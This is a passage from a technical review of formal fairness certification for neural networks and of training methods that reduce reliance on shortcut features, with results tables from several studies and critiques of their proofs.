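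Real networks take far more work. Urban and colleagues split the input space into regions where few hidden units could be either on or off, then analysed those regions exactly. They trained networks to predict income from census data and allowed up to 13 hours for each analysis. The table gives the best coverage among the three versions of their method. It covers all possible inputs and a group, making up 0.009% of the input space, defined by age, race, type of employer, marital status and occupation.

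| Hidden units | All inputs analysed | Narrow group analysed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 80 | 61.4% | over 99.9% |
| 320 | 24.3% | 99.9% |
| 1,280 | None | 99.9% |

Urban and colleagues conclude that the size of the input space matters more than the size of the network. A lender could therefore start by proving the property for the applicants it sees most often.

Biswas and Rajan tested 25 networks with 10 to 318 neurons. A standard solver settled only one of them in 30 hours. Their tool, Fairify, divides the inputs into regions and removes the neurons that are provably inactive in each region, so the solver has a smaller network to check. It settled 19 networks within 30 minutes each, and three more when it had an hour. In all 22, it found a pair of people who differed in the protected attribute and got different decisions, which is enough to disprove fairness. Proving that a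 network is fair would require covering every region.

Fairify sometimes also removes neurons that stayed inactive in 1,000 simulated cases but might activate in others. The certificate then applies only to the reduced network, so Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying that network instead of the original.

Kim and colleagues tested 32 networks, including those 25, and found counterexamples in every one. They also measured how much of the input space they could reach a definite answer for. The table shows five of their networks.

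| Task and attribute | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Time | Counterexamples | Same decision proved | Different decision proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, race | 6 | 10,000 | 101 s | 15 | 97.6% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Credit risk, age | 20 | 124 | 1 s | 9 | 99.8% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Bank marketing, age | 16 | 300 | 71 s | 5,135 | 87.0% | 0% | 13.0% |
| Credit risk, age | 20 | 9 | 7 s | 25,963 | 58.4% | 0% | 41.6% |
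| Income, sex | 13 | 128 | 4 min | 71,012 | 19.1% | 0% | 80.9% |

A network's size was a poor predictor of how hard it was to certify. After 15 splits, the method samples up to ten people from a region and leaves the region undecided if any of them would get a different decision with the attribute changed. Networks that often use the attribute therefore leave more of the space undecided, and a network that almost ignores it should be easier to certify. The percentages treat all combinations of inputs as equally likely, so they are not percentages of real applicants.

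Certificates can cover an entire input space. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) reports that Fairify certified specially initialised networks on every dataset tested, although these networks were less accurate. A network that gives everyone the same answer would also be certified, so a certificate has to be considered alongside the network's accuracy.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent results on how well verifiers compare two inputs. The verifiers had to determine whether small changes to all the inputs could change an output by more than a set amount. There were 817 such problems, on networks with 305 to 9,518 neurons. Bounds alone settled 115 problems, and splitting settled another 204. The other 498 remained open after time limits of seven minutes to two hours.

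### What a certificate covers

A certificate names a coordinate $j$, a range for it, a region $R$ for the other inputs and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. It guarantees that

$$|f(x_j, x_{\text{rest}}) - f(x_j', x_{\text{rest}})| \le \varepsilon$$

for all $x_j$ and $x_j'$ in the range and every $x_{\text{rest}}$ in $R$. A fairness certificate replaces the tolerance with the condition that the decision stays the same.

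The range matters even in the two-unit example. The output is exactly 1 for every $x_2$ from 0 to 1, but it falls to 0.9 at $x_2 = -1$, where the second ReLU is off. The region matters too. Ma and colleagues altered networks until they could prove that the protected attribute never changed the decision for 100 chosen training records. Across the full datasets, the attribute still changed the decision for an average of 0.43% of records, down from 10.56% before.

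A region can also include people who are unlikely to exist. One of Fairify's counterexamples is a pair of 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week and differ only in race. The network gives them different outputs, but a bank may never receive such an application. Narrowing the region to realistic people makes a proof easier, if the developer can describe which people are realistic.

Developers can account for known proxies by including them in the proof. If a proof shows that changing race, postcode or both never changes the decision, the model can't be using postcode to stand in for race. This requirement can be stricter than necessary. The earlier skin classifier, which subtracted the patch's strength from the redness around it, did not respond to real patches, but this could not be proved if the two inputs were allowed to vary separately. The proof also doesn't cover proxies that nobody named.

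### Why images and language are harder

To prove that a classifier ignores sticking plasters, a developer first has to define the set of images that differ only in the plaster, because a plaster does not correspond to a single input coordinate. One simple definition lets every pixel in a fixed area take any value, but that set also includes random noise and pictures of other lesions.

Suppose the area has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. For each of the three colours, a hidden unit gives half the values a weight of 0.01 and the other half a weight of −0.01. If the pixels can vary separately, the unit's weighted sum can be anything from −15.36 to 15.36. If the area is always a uniform colour, the weights cancel and the sum is always zero. A developer could therefore prove that the unit ignores plasters of any uniform colour in that position.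 The proof would not cover a plaster that is textured, shadowed or in a different position.

If the plaster can appear anywhere and the pixels under it can vary freely, the allowed images include ones where it covers the lesion. No useful classifier could give the same answer for every allowed image. A developer could define realistic plasters with an image generator and verify the generator and classifier together, but the certificate would cover only the plasters the generator can produce.

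Proving that a model ignores a concept, such as a patient's sex in an X-ray or the politeness of an email, is harder still because nobody has a formula for all the inputs that differ only in that concept. A verifier can check a finite list of word substitutions by running the model on each one, but the result doesn't extend to other ways of expressing the same idea. Biswas and Rajan therefore restrict their work to tabular data and note that models of images or language would need a different approach.

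Proofs are also harder to obtain for larger networks. Heo and colleagues recommend interval bounds on masked pixels only for networks with fewer than four layers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* describes networks with more than a few million neurons as a continuing challenge for verifiers in general. Fukuda and colleagues also considered much smaller image changes than a plaster would make. On a 256-level scale of pixel values, both images in a pair had to stay within 12 levels of a starting image and within three levels of each other.

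## Which kinds of training reduce real dependence on a feature?

Training reduces dependence on a feature most reliably when it constrains the model at values of the feature that the training images lack. Developers can change the feature during training, penalise its gradient over a range of values, or add images in which the feature points to the wrong class. In most experiments that compared them, these methods raised accuracy under distribution shift more than penalising the gradient at the training examples did. But each method constrains the model only for the changes included in training, so developers still have to test the trained model.

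### Changing the masked pixels during training

Instead of penalising the gradient, Heo and colleagues train the network to give the right label after the masked features change. Their objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_n \Big\{ \ell\big(f(x_n), y_n\big) + \alpha \max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x_n + \epsilon \odot m_n),\, y_n\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, $m_n$ is the mask, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so only masked pixels change, each by at most $\kappa$. The coefficient $\alpha$ weights the second term. The smoothstep classifier, which incurred no gradient penalty, does badly on this objective because removing the patch from a benign image raises its loss from 0.05 to 3.05.

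It is rarely practical to find the worst change exactly, so Heo and colleagues try three approximations:

- Random noise averages the loss over several random changes.
- Adversarial search follows the gradient of the loss in small steps towards a harmful change. It can miss the worst one. If it starts exactly at a training image, for example, the smoothstep classifier's zero gradient gives it no direction to follow.
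- Interval bounds give the lowest possible logit for the correct class and the highest possible logits for the others, and the network trains on that combination.

Random noise has little effect on a model's output when many pixels carry the shortcut, because the changes mostly cancel. In the earlier regression, the 100 irrelevant inputs each had a weight of about 0.009. Adding independent noise of standard deviation 1 to each input typically moves the output by 0.09, while moving all 100 inputs by 1 in the same direction moves it by 0.91.

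The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three training runs. For the digits, each digit is a group.

| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Random noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Adversarial search | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Interval bounds | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
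| Adversarial search and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

On Decoy-MNIST, where the decoy fills half the image, no method worked well alone, but both combinations reached at least 95% accuracy. The gradient measurements described earlier suggest that each part of the combination made up for a weakness of the other. The combinations helped less on the other datasets. On the leaf dataset, adding the gradient penalty to adversarial search lowered accuracy slightly, possibly by chance.

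The leaf photographs had no test set from outside the laboratory, so Heo and colleagues replaced every background pixel with one average colour. This shows how well the network performs without the original background, but not how it would respond to soil or a different nutrient solution. They also added noise of various strengths to the background and reported similar results.

Relative core sensitivity is higher when a model relies less on irrelevant regions. On six classes of Salient-Imagenet, it rose from 47.9 to 52.5 with the gradient penalty, to 58.7 with adversarial search, and to 65.0 with both.

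The skin results don't cover the most dangerous error, which is classifying a melanoma as benign because there is a patch beside it. The test set has no malignant images with patches, and only benign images with a patch have a mask, so the second term has no effect on malignant images. To check for this error, a developer would have to add plasters to malignant images, as Penzel and Denzler did.

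### Penalising the gradient throughout a neighbourhood

Ghitu and colleagues keep the gradient penalty but extend it beyond the training example. For one image, their loss is

$$L = \ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda \max_{\|\xi\| \le \epsilon} \big\| m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi) \big\|_2 .$$

The network pays for the largest masked gradient at any point it can reach by changing the masked features by up to $\epsilon$. If that largest gradient has length $\delta$, the output can change only a little within the neighbourhood. For any change $d$ to the masked features of length at most $\epsilon$,

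$$|f(x+d) - f(x)| = \left|\int_0^1 \nabla f(x+td)\cdot d \; dt\right| \le \delta\,\|d\| \le \delta\epsilon .$$

This is the mean value inequality, which extends the earlier bound (distance times the largest gradient along the path) to many pixels. It also holds for ReLU networks.

Ghitu and colleagues derive the looser bound $\delta\epsilon(1 + \epsilon/2)$ from a Taylor expansion, and one step of their proof is wrong. They argue that if the gradient never exceeds $\delta$ in the neighbourhood, the second derivatives cannot exceed $\delta$ either. A counterexample is

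$$f(t) = \frac{\delta}{k}\sin(kt).$$

The function's slope never exceeds $\delta$, but its second derivative reaches $\delta k$, which is 100 when $\delta = 0.1$ and $k = 1000$. The final bound is still true because $\delta\epsilon$ is already a valid limit and the faulty step only adds to it.

When the gradient is known only at the training example, the bound also needs the limit on curvature described earlier. A lemma in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* correctly includes that limit as a separate assumption.

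The guarantee weakens as the mask grows. If each of $k$ masked values can change by up to $\epsilon$, the total change can have a length of up to $\epsilon\sqrt{k}$, so the limit becomes $\delta\epsilon\sqrt{k}$. The factor $\sqrt{k}$ is 4 for a swatch of 16 grey pixels and about 55 for a colour patch of 32 by 32 pixels.

Ghitu and colleagues argue that Heo and colleagues' approach is particularly weak for large masks, because their limit on a linear model's irrelevant weights grows with $\sqrt{k}$. The limit grows only because their proof changes one input at a time. If all $k$ masked inputs can change together by $\epsilon$, the output can move by $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. Keeping this movement below $\tau$ keeps the length of the weight vector below $\tau/\epsilon$, whatever the size of the mask. In practice, the worst combination of changes is hard to find.

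### Three variants and their results

The largest gradient in a neighbourhood is also hard to compute, so Ghitu and colleagues estimate it by random sampling, adversarial search or interval bounds on the gradient. Sampling and search can miss the maximum, while interval bounds can overestimate it but not underestimate it.

Unlike the loss above, the paper's formulas for the three variants measure how much the gradient at a nearby point differs from the gradient at the training example. The logit $6x_2 - 3$ would incur no penalty, because its gradient is 6 everywhere. A developer who implements these formulas therefore also needs to penalise the gradient at the example, or the guarantee does not apply.

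The table gives worst-group accuracy and its standard deviation across training runs. Decoy-Derm consists of skin images with an added corner patch whose colour reveals the label in training.

| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Decoy-Derm | Skin lesions | Plant leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4 ± 1.7 | 48.4 ± 0.0 | 51.7 ± 3.1 | 52.5 ± 10.0 |
| Gradient penalty at the example | 85.4 ± 5.9 | 68.3 ± 8.8 | 63.0 ± 4.1 | 64.8 ± 20.6 |
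| Heo and colleagues' interval bounds and gradient penalty | 88.1 ± 1.9 | 70.1 ± 5.6 | 70.9 ± 2.1 | 76.0 ± 5.1 |
| Neighbourhood, random sampling | 88.9 ± 1.4 | 69.5 ± 0.4 | 78.2 ± 4.5 | 66.5 ± 29.2 |
| Neighbourhood, adversarial search | 89.5 ± 1.2 | 70.5 ± 1.3 | 66.7 ± 1.9 | 79.2 ± 5.7 |
| Neighbourhood, interval bounds | 94.7 ± 0.4 | 78.1 ± 4.9 | 71.5 ± 9.2 | 82.3 ± 1.1 |

Interval bounds on the gradient gave the best result on three of the four datasets, and their lead on Decoy-MNIST is large compared with the spread. On the skin lesions, they led Heo and colleagues' combination by 0.6 points, with a standard deviation of 9.2. Random sampling did best on the skin lesions, but its results on the leaves varied so much that its average is not very informative.

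The approach also helped with text. Ghitu and colleagues began every positive film review in the training set with the word "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah". In the test reviews, they inserted one of the two words at random. Worst-group accuracy was 0.1% with ordinary training, 64.7% with a gradient penalty and 83.0% with adversarial search, although the last two had standard deviations of 20 and 12 points. The search replaced marked words only with others from a fixed list, so the result may not extend to other names that predict the label.

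### Two versions of Decoy-MNIST

The same gradient penalty reached 46.2% worst-group accuracy in Heo and colleagues' experiment and 85.4% in Ghitu and colleagues' experiment because the two datasets, though they share a name, use different decoys. Heo and colleagues' decoy fills half the image, swaps sides with the digit at random, and always indicates a wrong digit at test time. Ghitu and colleagues use Ross and colleagues' small corner swatch, whose shade is random at test time and so sometimes still indicates the right digit. Heo and colleagues also used a network with three fully connected layers, while Ghitu and colleagues used one with a single hidden layer of 512 units.

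These differences do not explain everything. Heo and colleagues' combination of interval bounds and a gradient penalty scored 95.0% on their harder images but only 88.1% when Ghitu and colleagues ran it on the easier ones. The network or its settings probably lowered the second score, so the two sets of results can't be merged into one ranking.

When Ghitu and colleagues removed masks from the Decoy-MNIST training data, accuracy hardly changed for four of the methods, including the ordinary gradient penalty and their own adversarial search, but it fell quickly when they moved weight decay away from its tuned value. They suggest that in earlier work, weight decay may have controlled dependence on the shortcut more than the penalty did. As in the visual question answering experiments with random masks, higher accuracy does not show that the masks caused the improvement. The evidence that masks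 helped is clearer for the interval variant, which used no weight decay on this dataset and failed only when it had no masks at all.

### Penalising a hidden direction

Some shortcuts, such as a colour cast, cover the whole image, so a mask cannot isolate them. RR-ClArC instead penalises sensitivity to the shortcut in a hidden layer. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares it with several other ways of correcting a biased network.

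The developer first labels which images contain the shortcut, then estimates the direction $v$ in which it moves the layer's activations $a$. One estimate is the difference between the average activations with and without the shortcut, within a single class. Further training then adds the penalty

$$\lambda\,\Big(\nabla_a\big[m \cdot f(a)\big]\cdot v\Big)^2 ,$$

where $f(a)$ lists the logits and $m$ can hold a random 1 or −1 for each class. With two classes, let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the slopes of the logits along $v$. The penalty is proportional to $(g_1+g_2)^2$ when the signs agree and $(g_1-g_2)^2$ when they differ, which averages to $g_1^2 + g_2^2$. A shift shared by both logits therefore can't hide a difference between them.

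The penalty still acts only at the training images' activations, except at the last hidden layer of a network with a linear head, where the slope along $v$ is the same everywhere. If that slope is zero, moving any distance along $v$ leaves the logits unchanged. But a real shortcut may also move the activations in other directions.

### Adding images in which the shortcut misleads

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, or CFKD, changes the training data instead:

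1. An image generator alters each image slightly and realistically until the biased network changes its prediction.
2. A teacher, either a person or a trusted model, judges whether the correct class has changed too.
3. If it has not, the network reacted to something irrelevant. The altered image joins the training data with its original label.
4. The network trains further on the enlarged dataset.

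For example, the generator might add a patch to a malignant lesion. The biased network would classify the altered image as benign, but the teacher would still classify it as malignant. The training data would then include a malignant lesion with a patch, a combination it had lacked.

Delzer and Bender tested both methods under difficult conditions. Each dataset except the ovarian follicles had 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric versions, the shortcut matched the class in 98% of images. In the asymmetric versions, the shortcut was split evenly in one class and took the same value in 98% of images in the other. The rarest combinations of class and shortcut had eight training and two validation images each. The table gives average accuracy across the four combinations, followed by accuracy on the worst one.

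| Task and shortcut | Version | Uncorrected | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, background brightness | Symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| | Asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, watermark | Symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| | Asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond hair, sex | Symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
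| | Asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Cancer in tissue, colour cast (Camelyon17) | Symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| | Asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Growth stage of follicles, size | As collected | 72.5 / 48.1 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

CFKD had the higher average in seven of the nine cases, but it had an advantage because its teacher was a model trained on data without the correlation. In practice, a human expert would have to supply that knowledge.

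Neither RR-ClArC nor CFKD raised average accuracy on the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, whose images come from two hospitals with different colour casts. RR-ClArC improved accuracy on the worst group, but CFKD reduced it. Three simpler methods raised average accuracy to between 81.0% and 81.8%: Group DRO, retraining the head on balanced data, and projecting the shortcut's direction out of a hidden layer.

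Delzer and Bender could not find out why CFKD failed. The altered tissue images looked plausible to them, but without pathology expertise they could not tell whether a change to the cells should have changed the diagnosis. A developer would need a pathologist to check those images, and then a separate test on real images from both hospitals.

Even where CFKD worked, the correction may not last. Delzer and Bender retrained only the network's final layer, so a new head trained on biased data could use the shortcut again, as in Deng and colleagues' CelebA experiments.

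### A claim of "provable invariance"

Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, make the stronger claim that a hidden-layer penalty enforces "provable invariance" to all the known shortcuts, but they give no theorem to support this.

Their method trains a separate encoder to recognise each shortcut and adds the encoders' outputs to the image's features while the classifier trains. It then removes these outputs and fine-tunes the network with a penalty. For an image with features $h$ in the last hidden layer, and encoder output $b_j$ for shortcut $j$, the penalty is

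$$0.01\sum_j \big(\nabla_h L \cdot l_j\big)^2, \qquad l_j = b_j - \frac{h\cdot b_j}{\|h\|^2}\,h ,$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy. The vector $l_j$ is the part of $b_j$ at right angles to $h$.

With two classes and a linear head, a penalty of exactly zero does prove something. Unless the loss gradient is itself zero, no movement of $h$ along $l_j$ can change the prediction. But $l_j$ need not be the direction in which the shortcut moves the features. Suppose that $h = (c, s)$ contains the core feature and the shortcut, that $b = (0, 1)$ points along the shortcut, and that the classifier computes $z = c + s$. For an image with $h = (1, 1)$,

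$$l = (0,1) - \tfrac{1}{2}(1,1) = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

The gradient of $z$ is $(1, 1)$, which is perpendicular to $l$, so the penalty is zero. Yet changing the shortcut from 1 to −1 lowers $z$ from 2 to 0. The proof covers only changes that raise the shortcut and lower the core feature by the same amount. An image with $h = (1, -1)$ would be penalized, but such images are rare when the shortcut nearly always matches the class.

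The claim is less plausible for two more reasons. The encoders are separate networks, so a shortcut may not have the same direction in their features as in the main network's. The penalty also uses the gradient of the loss, which is close to zero when the network is confident and correct. With $z = 4$ and a slope of 6 along $l$, the penalty is about 0.0001, less than 1% of the cross-entropy.

The new method brought a measurable but incomplete improvement. In one test, the colours of a digit and its background both predicted the label. At the strongest correlation, accuracy on unbiased test images was 25.5% with ordinary training, 69.5% with the best earlier method and 74.6% with the new one. At a weaker correlation, the new method reached 96.1%. The digits were equally informative at both levels, so the lower accuracy at the strongest correlation suggests that the network still used the colours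 or had learned less about the digits. On CelebA, a measure of how much the model exaggerates the link between sex and make-up fell only from 0.37 to 0.35. Dwivedi and colleagues acknowledge that sex and make-up remain partly entangled.

### Annotation, computation and tuning

Masks take human effort, but a few good ones may be enough. Ghitu and colleagues found that masks on 20% of the training images could suppress a shortcut effectively. The quality of the masks mattered more than their number. Shrinking them had little effect, but enlarging them did the most harm because they then covered core features.

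*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training* avoids human annotation by using a greyscale copy of each image as a guide to which parts matter. This could reward reliance on the wrong feature. For example, a metal hospital token appears bright on an X-ray, so the guide would mark it as important.

RR-ClArC needs labels for the shortcut instead of masks. When Delzer and Bender obtained these labels by clustering heatmaps, RR-ClArC's average accuracy on the follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below that of the uncorrected network. CFKD needs no such labels, but its teacher has to judge four altered images for every original, which comes to 4,000 altered images for most of these datasets.

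The methods also need more computation. Adversarial search needs extra passes through the network for every training image, and interval arithmetic can take up to four times as long as an ordinary forward and backward pass. An epoch of RR-ClArC took between 10% and 100% longer than ordinary training. CFKD required the most computation in Delzer and Bender's comparison, because it also involves training an image generator and producing the altered images.

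Some methods lose accuracy on other images. Heo and colleagues' combination of adversarial search and gradient penalty raised accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 69.6%, but lowered it on malignant lesions from 79.6% to 70.4%. On Salient-Imagenet, however, Ghitu and colleagues' adversarial search kept accuracy at 99.1% and raised relative core sensitivity from 48.5 to 68.5. Their interval variant was more fragile, and its accuracy dropped sharply when they changed the number of layers without retuning it. Its certified gradient range still stayed close to zero, so a tight gradient bound does not show that a network has learned the task.

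Developers also need images in which the shortcut misleads to choose good settings, a requirement that is easy to overlook. Heo and colleagues had such images for Decoy-MNIST, where the validation decoys pointed to wrong digits. Delzer and Bender had only two for each rare combination. A network that is right on half of such images has a one-in-four chance of getting both right, so about five of 20 equally poor settings would look perfect on that group. RR-ClArC was affected most because it has many settings, including a penalty strength that Delzer and Bender varied from 0.1 to 10 million. A developer therefore needs more images with the shortcut changed, kept out of both training and tuning, to find out whether the chosen network still depends on it.
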